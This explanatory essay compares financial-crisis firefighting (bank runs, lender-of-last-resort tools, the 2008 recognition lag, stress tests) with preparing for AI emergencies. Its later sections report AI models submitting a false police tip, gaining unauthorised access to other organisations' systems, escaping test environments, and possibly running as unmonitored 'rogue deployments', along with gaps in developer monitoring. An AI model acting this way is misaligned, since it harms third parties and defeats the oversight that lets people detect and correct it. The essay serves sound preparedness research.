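# Financial crisis firefighting as a template for fast-moving AI emergencies

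## How a financial panic works and what counts as an AI emergency

In a run, or panic, many of a bank's short-term creditors (its depositors, or firms that have lent to it overnight) withdraw their money at once because each expects the others to withdraw. A run can destroy a sound bank in days, and when runs spread to other banks, they cut off credit to households and businesses that had no part in the original trouble. Finance ministries and central banks have repeatedly had to stop runs at short notice and with poor information.

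Governments and researchers are now planning for AI emergencies. They have almost no experience to draw on, so some borrow from finance. For example, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) compares one part of a response to runaway AI systems with the automatic halts that stop trading on stock exchanges. Whether this makes sense depends on how a financial run works and how official tools affect it.

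### Why a sound bank can fail

Banks borrow short and lend long. A depositor can withdraw her money today, but the household that borrowed it for a mortgage will repay over decades. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model of the consequences of this mismatch, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates it with numbers simple enough to check by hand.

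Suppose 100 people have $1 each. A long-term investment turns each dollar into $2 after two periods, but returns only the original $1 if sold after one. Everyone knows that 25 people will need their money early, but not yet which 25. A person who invests alone therefore ends up with $1 if they need the money early and $2 if they don't.

A bank can make that gamble less risky. It invests the whole $100 and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells $32 of its investment to pay them. The remaining $68 grows to $136, and the 75 patient depositors share it, at about $1.81 each. On average, the deposit pays a little less than investing alone ($1.68 against $1.75), but cautious people prefer it because it works as a kind of insurance, making the bad outcome less bad.

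The weak point is that the bank cannot tell who really needs the money. The 75 patient depositors can withdraw early too, and whether that is sensible depends on how many others do it. If *n* people withdraw early, each person who waits receives, in dollars:

(100 − 1.28*n*) × 2 / (100 − *n*)

| People who withdraw early | Investment the bank must sell | Left for each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
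| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $51.20 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $71.68 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $72.96 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | $100.00 (everything) | nothing |

Waiting pays more than the $1.28 on offer for withdrawing now only if no more than 56 people withdraw. Two outcomes are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what depositors expect. If everybody expects only the 25 to withdraw, the other 75 do best by waiting, and only 25 withdraw. If everybody expects a run, each does best by joining the line, because the first 78 get their $1.28, the next person gets 16 cents and the last 21 get nothing. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone.

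The run leaves depositors much worse off as a group, even though the investment itself was sound. They receive $100 in total instead of $168. The $68 difference represents real economic losses, such as projects that borrowers abandon when banks call in their loans early.

Moving from the good outcome to the bad one takes a large shift in beliefs, so Diamond argues that the trigger must be something nearly all depositors see and know that the others see. A false newspaper story is enough, since readers who know it is false may still expect their neighbours to act on it. (By the same logic, a promise that everybody believes can end a run.)

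The bank could prevent runs by promising $1 for early withdrawals instead of $1.28, but depositors would then gain nothing over investing alone. Diamond and Dybvig show that the promise of more than $1 makes the bank both useful and fragile. The bank could also announce that it will pay the first 25 people in line and then close the counter until the investment matures. In the example this removes any reason to run, because every patient depositor is sure of $1.81 whatever the others do. It works less well if the number of people who need their money early varies from year to year, because in some years the counter will close before all of them are paid.

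The depositors in the model can stand for any short-term creditor. In 2008, many of the creditors who pulled their money were firms, and many of the borrowers they pulled it from were investment banks and funds outside the traditional banking system.

### Illiquid or insolvent

In an older account of runs, which Diamond and Dybvig trace to the economist Irving Fisher in 1911, depositors hurry to cut their losses because the bank's assets really have lost value. The 1983 model excludes this possibility by assuming a riskless investment. Real crises usually mix the two kinds of run, and officials have to work out how much each contributes.

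An illiquid firm owns enough to pay its debts eventually but lacks the cash to pay them now. An insolvent firm owes more than it owns. When all 100 depositors turn up at the bank in the example, it is illiquid, because it owes $128 and can raise only $100 today, but would have $200 if it could wait. If half of its borrowers default, the investment will never be worth more than $100. The bank still owes $128, so it is insolvent, and waiting no longer helps. In both cases the bank looks the same from outside, and depositors have the same reason to hurry, because whoever arrives first gets the full amount. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* calls this a first-mover advantage.

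A finance ministry can struggle to tell solvent firms from insolvent ones, because solvency depends on the value of a firm's assets, and a panic changes that value. Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson (2019), who in 2008 respectively headed the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), its New York branch and the US Treasury, describe how this happens in *Firefighting*. Firms short of cash sell assets at any price, which traders call a fire sale. Lower prices then oblige investors who bought on credit to put up more cash, which forces further sales. Brookings' *Charting the Financial Crisis* adds a slower loop through the wider economy, in which weakened banks lend less, people spend less, growth slows, and more institutions look weak.

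Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies with government charters, show how little an official could settle from a firm's accounts. Together they guaranteed nearly $4.4 trillion of debt, half of all US mortgages. By March 2008 house prices had fallen 9 percent from their peak. The companies might survive if the fall was nearly over, but they were already ruined if prices had much further to drop. A long panic would itself push prices lower. An official who has to decide by Sunday night whether a firm can repay a loan is therefore partly forecasting whether the rescue will work.

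### The four basic tools

The most familiar tool is lending by a central bank as lender of last resort. During a panic, it lends to firms that nobody else will lend to and takes their loans or securities as collateral. In the example, it would lend the bank $128. The bank would pay everyone at the counter, keep the investment until it grew to $200, and repay the loan. But firms may refuse the help. Early in the 2007 crisis, banks avoided the Federal Reserve's regular lending window because they feared that borrowing there would make them look troubled, so the Fed also began to auction loans.

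A guarantee is a promise by the state to pay creditors if the firm cannot. If the firm is sound and creditors believe the promise, nobody runs and the state pays nothing. Diamond explains that governments are better placed than private insurers to offer guarantees because they can tax, so they can cover a huge loss without holding reserves. In September 2008 the US Treasury guaranteed about $3.2 trillion in money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts.

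Neither of these makes an insolvent firm solvent. The bank that owes $128 and owns $100 is $28 short, and a loan only changes whom it owes. It needs new capital, meaning money from owners, who bear losses before creditors do. Private investors rarely supply capital in a panic. The US government began supplying it in October 2008 by buying shares in banks, and its largest programme eventually put $205 billion into 707 of them.

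The remaining tool is orderly closure. An authority takes control of the failed firm, keeps its essential services going, sells what it can and decides who bears the losses. In 2008 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency that insures US bank deposits, could do this with an ordinary bank, but no US agency could do it with an investment bank such as Lehman Brothers.

All four can shield someone from the results of a bad bet, which creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Bernanke and colleagues accept this risk. They would let firms fail in ordinary turmoil, but they think that once a whole system is in danger, doing too little is much worse than doing too much. They are defending their own decisions, but the example of the run partly supports their view, because a measure that cuts expected withdrawals from 90 to 70 leaves every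 depositor with the same reason to run.

Most of the evidence on how these tools perform under pressure comes from four episodes:

- **March 1933:** After weeks of runs, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States on 6 March, and the government let those it judged sound reopen in stages from 13 March.
- **August 2007 to May 2009:** Trouble in mortgage markets surfaced when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds on 9 August 2007, became a general panic after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, and eased by the time US regulators published their stress tests of the largest banks on 7 May 2009.
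- **March 2020:** As COVID-19 shut down economies, investors rushed to turn almost everything into cash, US government bonds included, and the Federal Reserve brought back several of its 2008 lending programmes within days.
- **March 2023:** Depositors pulled $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, on 9 March; it failed the next day, and by the evening of Sunday 12 March the US government had guaranteed all its deposits.

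### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system or its misuse causes, or is about to cause, severe harm faster than ordinary procedures can respond. A discriminatory hiring algorithm can do serious harm, but it isn't an emergency in this sense because courts and regulators can deal with it at their usual pace. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the term similarly, examining whether the US government could detect and respond to "time-sensitive" threats from AI. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

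Loss of control is the kind of AI emergency with the least precedent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts worked on, applies the term to scenarios where general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This would require systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or permission to move money. Experts disagree sharply about the odds. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible result. According to the report, the systems of 2025 showed early signs of the necessary abilities but fell well short of them. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

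Gruetzemacher treats the two halves of that definition separately. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan can't help, and only work done beforehand is useful. If it is extremely costly, responders need containment, which means stopping a harm from spreading before anyone has removed its cause. He also distinguishes an AI system that works against its operators from an accident that involves no intent, such as when many automated agents compete for electricity or for cash in financial markets and exhaust the supply before people can step in. He counts slow over-dependence on AI as this kind of accident too. It may be a grave problem, but it unfolds over years, so it is not an emergency in the sense used here.

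*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Somebody has to notice the copying, some agency has to take charge, and that agency needs the legal power to make the cloud provider shut the machines down.

An AI-enabled cyberattack is closer to what governments already know. In November 2025 one developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* stated that, at that point, no AI system was known to have carried out a real attack from start to finish alone. A year later the European Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and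 three other firms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

That affair is a useful test of the definition. The agents had got out of test environments, so it partly resembles both a cyberattack and a loss of control. But in early December 2026, more than seven weeks after Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was published, the Commission was still assessing the replies of the companies, which could be fined up to 3 percent of yearly sales. It was treating the matter as a legal compliance question, and a problem that can wait for that process is an incident. The same agents in a power grid's control system would probably be an emergency.

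In an AI-enabled biological attack, someone uses AI to obtain or design a pathogen and then releases it. One study found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. During 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. It is uncertain how much such help raises the real danger, since an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. By the time doctors notice an outbreak, the attacker may have long since finished using AI, and public health services would handle most of the response.

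Mengesha and colleagues add a fourth class, the use of AI to concentrate power. It fits poorly with the comparison to financial firefighting, because emergency responses also concentrate power. In a pilot exercise, they also judged that existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber scenarios than to loss of control. This ranking is tentative because they rated only 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list, none more than twice. It is still plausible, since states have had health agencies and cybersecurity centres for years but have never had to recapture an AI system.

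### What money can and cannot do

Three of the four financial tools are money or a promise to pay it. They work because frightened creditors want cash, and a central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs to meet that demand. A loan would not stop an AI system from copying itself across data centres or a virus from spreading.

The financial response also depends on more than money. Orderly closure depends at least as much on legal authority, and the bank in Diamond's example ends the run without outside money by closing its counter after 25 withdrawals. Officials in the four episodes also had to spot the danger, find out who was exposed, agree among themselves, get private firms to act and call their counterparts abroad. Much of that seems likely to carry over to an AI emergency. Some of it may not, because it was backed by money. Creditors, for example, believe a finance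 minister's announcement largely because the minister can pay. The question is therefore which parts of the financial response would still work without money.

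## The delay between early warnings and decisive action in 2007 and 2008

Before officials can lend, guarantee or close anything, they have to notice that something is wrong. Noticing requires no money, so the lessons should carry over fairly directly to an AI emergency. Officials did this badly in 2007 and 2008, when about eighteen months passed between the first big failures of American mortgage lenders and the first measure to strengthen the whole banking system.

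The recognition lag is the time between the first usable warning and the first action large enough to matter. It has four steps: a signal appears, somebody understands it, somebody has the authority to respond, and somebody acts.

| Step | Date | What happened | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Early 2007 | Lenders to risky borrowers fail | |
| Understanding | March 2008 | The US Treasury starts planning for a shortage of capital across the banking system | About a year |
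| Authority | 3 October 2008 | Congress approves the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund | Over six months |
| Action | 13 October 2008 | The Treasury presents banks with a plan to buy their shares | Ten days |

The second date is a matter of judgement because some agencies understood the problem much sooner than others. But on any reasonable dating, agencies took longer to understand it than to act on it.

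### From failing lenders to a failing system

On 28 March 2007 Ben Bernanke told Congress that the damage from subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) seemed likely to be contained. Five days later New Century, a large subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy. According to Econlib, people still thought the problem was confined to a few marginal institutions.

Swagel (2009), who was the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy at the time, describes in *The Financial Crisis* how the department was already studying foreclosures by May 2007. His staff predicted them from economic conditions and past foreclosure rates, and told other agencies that month that the problem would peak in 2008 and then subside. Their model did not account for how careless mortgage lending had been since 2005. Many recent borrowers were defaulting within months, which a cooling economy could not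 explain. Staff at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), who had already reported that housing was getting worse and that banks would suffer, pointed out the omission. They had the right diagnosis more than a year before the rescue, but the FDIC could only urge others to act on it.

The trouble spread on 9 August, when BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Investors also stopped lending to structured investment vehicles (SIVs), which banks had set up off their balance sheets to hold long-term assets funded by short-term borrowing. The SIVs were therefore as exposed to a run as the bank in Diamond's example.

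That autumn the Treasury proposed a common pool, soon known as the Super-SIV, that would buy assets from the SIVs for a fee and hold them until markets recovered. *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, by Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who worked on the crisis at the Treasury, explains that Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase were to put together more than $75 billion. Officials compared the situation to mad cow disease, because investors could not tell which securities were bad and so avoided them all.

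The plan failed, with the banks disagreeing about prices and some feeling that the Treasury was forcing the scheme on them. The Treasury had no money to offer and no power to make them take part, and the banks took the assets back onto their own books. Swagel adds that a pause does little for banks that lack capital. Lack of capital turned out to be the real problem, but officials had treated possible insolvency as illiquidity.

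Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson was urging firms to raise capital privately. Some raised more than $83 billion in total in the second half of 2007, but on expensive terms that did little to calm anyone. Most of the other large firms he approached refused, partly because they feared that asking investors for money would make them look weak.

In mid-March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and the Federal Reserve financed its sale to JPMorgan Chase over a weekend. Treasury staff then worked in earnest on a "break-the-glass" memo of options for a worse emergency. But the Fed had also begun lending to other investment banks, and Treasury officials and many Wall Street economists thought this had removed the risk of another sudden collapse. For several months conditions seemed to improve.

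Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds that month, but the guarantee covered only one market. The plan of 13 October set aside $250 billion for banks across the country, including healthy ones.

### Why the Federal Reserve was slow

The Fed had better data and more economists than almost anyone, so a lack of information is a poor explanation for its slowness. In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) looked for a better explanation in the transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Their earlier working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, covers meetings from 2000 to 2008. They read the transcripts closely and also used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of a text belongs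 to each group.

Committee members discussed events mainly in macroeconomic terms throughout. They talked about housing, subprime lending and mortgage-backed securities but never connected them. Even after Lehman failed, they showed surprisingly little recognition that a meltdown was under way. Swagel's foreclosure forecast went wrong in a similar way, since it assumed that bad mortgages were a result of the wider economy when they were themselves the threat.

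Golub, Kaya and Reay studied a wider range of Fed documents and found that officials knew about the relevant market developments but seldom paid attention to them. In 1998, the Fed had arranged a private rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose failure threatened many large banks. Yet only 12 of 14,253 Fed documents from 1998 to 2008 mentioned the case, according to a summary on VoxEU.

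The transcripts probably understate what the Fed's leaders knew. Much of the discussion of the crisis took place outside the Federal Open Market Committee, because Bernanke and the Board of Governors decided on emergency loans to particular firms. The Daily Beast's *Federal Open Markets Committee Was Clueless to Financial Crisis* notes that officials spoke more about inflation than about recession at the committee's meeting on 16 September 2008. Two days later, Bernanke and Paulson asked congressional leaders for $700 billion. The study is good evidence that a shared way of thinking can stop people from connecting facts they already know, but weaker evidence about when the people in charge understood the danger.

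### The danger of asking and being refused

Even officials who saw the danger could not act without authority from Congress. By the spring of 2008 the Treasury had a list of what it might need. Swagel thought Congress would agree only once Paulson and Bernanke could say the crisis was imminent, and by then it might be too late.

Asking sooner was also risky. Jester and colleagues recall a concern that if Congress refused, the request might "precipitate the market collapse we were trying to prevent". A finance minister's public plea for emergency powers could be the kind of trigger Diamond describes. Creditors would learn that the government expected a disaster and, if the request were refused, that it had no means of stopping one.

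Later events gave this fear some support. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected TARP by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell 8.8 percent, wiping out more than $1 trillion. But markets had already been in a panic for two weeks, so the fall doesn't show that a refusal in March would have started a panic.

The case of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies, suggests otherwise. On 13 July 2008 Paulson publicly asked for the power to lend to them and invest in them, and the legislation passed in 17 days, before either had collapsed. The request did not cause a run, but it did not restore confidence either, and the companies' shares kept falling. So Congress was sometimes willing to act early, at least when the danger was specific and already visible in the markets. It might still have refused a general fund for banks. Swagel concedes that readers will find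 his account defensive, and former officials have an interest in believing that they could not have asked sooner.

### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

There is also a case for acting slowly, since early action costs money, can protect firms that ought to fail, and may address the wrong problem. In December 2007 the Treasury got mortgage companies to agree to freeze interest rates for some subprime borrowers, because many people believed that scheduled rate increases were driving foreclosures. Swagel reports that the increases turned out not to be the fundamental cause.

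When crises are rare, most alarms are false even if the warning system is fairly good. Suppose a serious crisis happens in one year out of 25, and a warning system catches 80 percent of crises but also goes off in 10 percent of calm years. In an average century, the 4 crisis years will produce 3.2 alarms and the 96 calm years will produce 9.6, so only a quarter of the alarms will be real.

Whether to act on one depends on the stakes. Acting pays if

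probability that the alarm is real × loss prevented > cost of acting

If early action costs $50 billion and prevents a loss of $400 billion, it pays whenever the alarm has more than a 12.5 percent chance of being real. At 25 percent, doing nothing costs $100 billion on average, so officials should act, even though three times out of four they will have spent the $50 billion for nothing and will have to explain why. (These figures are invented, and the answer depends on them.)

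The calculation changes for the Treasury because its request for powers might itself start the panic. Suppose the probability of this is *q*. Acting then costs, on average, $50 billion + *q* × $400 billion. If *q* is more than 12.5 percent, this exceeds the $100 billion expected cost of doing nothing, and officials do better to keep quiet. They can still prepare in private. A plan that costs $1 billion and would reduce the eventual loss by a tenth, or $40 billion, is worth writing if the chance of a crisis is above 2.5 percent.

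Waiting can also be sensible if it brings information in time. Suppose acting at once costs $50 billion and the alarm has a one in four chance of being real. A month's delay would settle whether it is, but would add $20 billion of damage if so. Waiting would then cost $70 billion in one case out of four and nothing otherwise, an average of $17.5 billion. In 2007 officials could reasonably have thought they were in this position, because the economy grew strongly in the middle of the year. But waiting saves money only if the remedy will still work at the end of the month, and a run can make it ineffective within days.

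### Undetected incidents and disputed thresholds in AI

AI developers log what their systems do in tests, so the first sign of an AI emergency may sit unread for weeks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, includes a minor example. The company had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms.

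Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The company took nine more days to tell the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the police had not noticed the tip because it had gone to spam. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

In this case, nearly all of the lag came before anyone had seen the signal. Anthropic had the authority to change its own tests, and it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The company judged that this and the other cases in the report had minimal impact. A single false form is also easy to miss, so 72 days may be a poor guide to how long a dangerous event would go unnoticed.

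But a more serious incident took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe. As with the mortgages of 2005 to 2007, the evidence was on file, but the first search didn't cover the part that contained it.

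Disputes can also delay the response after someone notices a warning sign. Some developers promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Near a threshold, tests may not settle whether the model has crossed it. If safeguards have to wait for proof, every dispute over the tests delays them further. The developer often runs the tests and also bears the burden of a positive result, so it has a reason to keep arguing.

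A similar dispute arose over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. In July their regulator said both had adequate capital. This was correct under the legal definition, which counted tax assets that the companies could use only if they became profitable again. In August a Morgan Stanley team working for the Treasury concluded that both looked deeply insolvent. The regulator's examiners took time to accept this, and the government did not take control of the companies until 7 September.

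Anthropic avoided that kind of wait when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stricter safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it applied them as a precaution. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude 4 You* that a developer that might soon need such safeguards needs them now. This makes sense when a false alarm does little harm, and Anthropic expected these safeguards to block questions on only a very narrow set of topics. The argument is much harder to apply to a disruptive step such as withdrawing a widely used model, because the people harmed by a false alarm would demand stronger evidence first.

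## Not knowing who is exposed to whom

Once officials accept that something is wrong, both they and lenders need to know whom it can hurt. A firm knows its own counterparties (the other sides of its loans, trades and derivative contracts), but usually not theirs. When a large borrower fails, a lender that cannot tell which other borrowers had money at stake is safest cutting off all of them, including many that had no dealings with the failed firm.

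### Ten banks in a circle

*Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (Caballero and Simsek, 2013) shows how this ignorance can lead banks in general to pull back after a modest loss. In the model, the banks form a circle, and each has lent to one neighbour. Suppose there are ten, A to J. B has lent $3 billion to A, C has lent $3 billion to B, and so on round to A, which has lent $3 billion to J. Each bank also has $0.4 billion in cash and $0.6 billion in securities, so it can raise $1 billion quickly if buyers pay full price for the securities.

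Bank A suddenly has to pay an outsider $2.5 billion, ahead of its other debts. It raises its $1 billion but still falls $1.5 billion short on its debt to B. B raises $1 billion and falls $0.5 billion short on its debt to C. C can cover that gap, so it pays D in full. A and B have failed, but D to J have lost nothing.

If every bank can see the whole circle, only A, B and C sell securities and hoard cash. The other seven know they are safe, and their $2.8 billion of cash is more than enough to buy the $1.8 billion of securities on sale, so prices hold.

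Suppose each bank knows only which bank it has lent to. B knows it will take a loss, but each of the other eight thinks it might be in C's position. Banks in the model prepare for the worst case they think possible, so all ten sell. The only buyers left are outsiders, who pay, say, half price. Each bank can then raise only $0.7 billion, the losses spread one bank further, and C fails too.

| Payment A has to make | Every bank sees the circle | Each bank sees only its own loan |
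|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | 2 sell, 1 fails | 2 sell, 1 fails |
| $1.8 billion | 2 sell, 1 fails | 2 sell and 1 fails, or 10 sell and 2 fail |
| $2.5 billion | 3 sell, 2 fail | 10 sell, 3 fail |

At $1.8 billion the outcome depends on expectations, as in Diamond's bank run. If banks expect full prices, they know the losses will stop at B, so they keep buying. But if they expect half prices, they fear the losses will reach C, so they sell, and their selling produces the low prices they expected.

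At $2.5 billion, seven banks that would have been safe sell anyway. An accurate public map of the circle would make them buyers again without any loans. Caballero and Simsek also argue that a small tax on all the banks to rescue bank A can leave every one of them better off. No bank would contribute voluntarily, because none takes into account how much its contribution reassures the others.

Real banks are not linked in a circle, and few lenders plan only for the worst case, though the authors argue that ordinary caution is enough for their main results. Critics of such models also point out that simulations of real banking networks rarely produce long chains of failures, but the chain in the example is short. Not knowing who is exposed to whom adds only one failure, and most of the damage comes from healthy banks that stop buying.

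### Lehman, AIG and the money market funds

By 2008 the real network was much harder to see. *Nonbank Financial Institutions* (Alvarez and Dudley, 2018), written by two people who were senior Federal Reserve officials during the crisis, describes how the path from saver to borrower had lengthened. A broker might make a mortgage and sell it to be bundled into a security, which a structured investment vehicle would then buy with money borrowed from a money market fund. Credit derivatives had grown from almost nothing in the early 2000s to about $60 trillion in face value. The most common kind, the credit default swap, works like insurance. The seller collects a fee and pays the buyer if a particular borrower defaults.

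Lehman Brothers was a party to more than 900,000 derivative contracts when it went bankrupt. Other firms had bought and sold credit default swaps on Lehman's debt, and traders guessed that the sellers might owe as much as $400 billion. When the swaps were settled five weeks later, most of the claims cancelled out, and the sellers paid $5.2 billion. During the worst of the panic, nobody had been able to show that the sellers would owe so little.

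The insurer AIG was a real danger because one of its units had sold protection on about $440 billion of debt, some of it backed by subprime mortgages. Its supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks. As the mortgage securities lost value, AIG had to hand its customers more and more collateral, and officials learned how much cash it needed only days before it ran out. On 16 September 2008 the Fed agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. A large shareholder later challenged the legality of the rescue in court. AIG did not publish the names of its main counterparties until March 2009. Goldman Sachs, Société Générale and Deutsche Bank had received the most money.

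Also on 16 September, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, announced that its $1 shares were worth 97 cents. It held $785 million of Lehman debt, little more than 1 percent of its assets. Investors in other funds could not check whether their funds held Lehman debt too, because funds published their holdings only once a quarter and weeks late. They withdrew about $300 billion in a week. Better information might not have stopped every investor from withdrawing once the run had begun.

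Collateral did little to make up for not knowing a borrower's exposures. Alvarez and Dudley note that many overnight lenders to investment banks held good securities against their loans but had no way to sell them if the borrower failed. These lenders stopped lending to any firm that looked doubtful.

Judge (2016) argues in *The First Year* that the Fed had thirteen months to find out which firms were exposed to one another. When a shortage of cash follows an outside shock, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, central bank lending usually ends it. If the shortage persists despite heavy lending, firms probably lack information about each other's risks or doubt each other's capital. Judge proposes that the central bank use its control over scarce cash to get answers from borrowers, then share what the market needs to know. But banks were already avoiding the Fed's lending window, and searching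 questions would have given them another reason to stay away.

### The 2009 stress test

By February 2009 investors no longer trusted the banks' own accounts, so US regulators set out to produce figures that investors would trust. The regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

The regulators wrote two economic scenarios. In the harsher one, house prices fell 22 percent in 2009 and unemployment passed 10 percent in 2010. Each bank estimated its losses on each type of loan over two years and the income available to absorb them. More than 150 supervisors, economists and other specialists compared the banks' estimates and adjusted those that looked too optimistic. They then worked out how much capital each bank needed at the time to stay above a common minimum at the end of 2010.

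The results for each bank came out on 7 May. In the harsher scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion. Ten of them needed a total of $75 billion more capital, including $34 billion for Bank of America. Bank shares jumped the next day, and Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley sold billions of dollars of new shares almost at once. By November, nine of the ten had covered their shortfalls without new government money.

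It is hard to say how much of this was due to the information. Bank shares had been recovering since early March. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino, economists at the New York Fed, later found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. The Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise its own, so regulators could publish a bad result without starting a run on that bank. European regulators were less convincing in July 2010. They passed Ireland's two largest banks, and within months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

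### New databases and the collapse of Archegos

After the crisis, governments tried to record who was exposed to whom before another one began. In September 2009, G20 leaders agreed that firms should report derivative trades to central databases called trade repositories. Regulators also introduced the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for each company. Large groups such as Lehman had traded through hundreds of subsidiaries, and a database is little use if one firm appears in it under several names. US money market funds began reporting their holdings monthly, and large hedge funds began filing confidential reports on their borrowing.

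Archegos was exempt from the hedge fund reports because it was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money. It used swaps that paid it the gains on a few companies' shares while its banks held the shares, which kept its name off public lists of large shareholders. By March 2021 it had bets of about $160 billion, backed by $36 billion of its own money. Each bank saw only its own trades with Archegos, which lied to them about the rest. When the shares fell, the banks lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse.

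US rules requiring firms to report such swaps took effect that November, eight months too late. In Europe, trade repositories already held records of many of the trades, but nobody had combined them in time. In 2022, the EU's markets regulator used those records to reconstruct how the position had grown.

### Copies, hidden uses and dependent services

In an AI emergency, officials would need to know where a model is running. Product launches are a poor guide, because developers use new models internally before release and never release some of them. Developers may not know everywhere their models are running either. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running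 without human knowledge.

Officials who know where a model is may still not know which safeguards apply, because protection can differ between routes to the same model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms.

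Responders may be unable to trace everyone who holds a copy of an AI model. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained weights), and nobody can list or recall all the copies. A closed model has fewer copies, but several cloud companies may hold them, and a thief could have another.

Officials would also need to know which services depend on the model. Organisations faced a similar problem in December 2021, when a serious flaw became public in Log4j, a free component of a vast number of programs. They had to search their own systems to find out whether they used it, and one US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. A hospital that learned of a dangerous fault in a widely used AI model might not know whether its scheduling or records software relied on it. Its safest choice might be to switch off everything that could, much as the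 lender cuts off every borrower. The comparison with lending is only partial, because one hospital's shutdown does not make another hospital's software more dangerous. But missing information would still lead to the shutdown of many systems that the fault did not affect.

### An examiner who cannot publish the evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic are perhaps the closest thing in AI to a stress test. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's internal report on whether its models might act against its wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. However, the public version of Anthropic's own report left out some examples that had led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

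In November the restrictions affected METR's own text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR could publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

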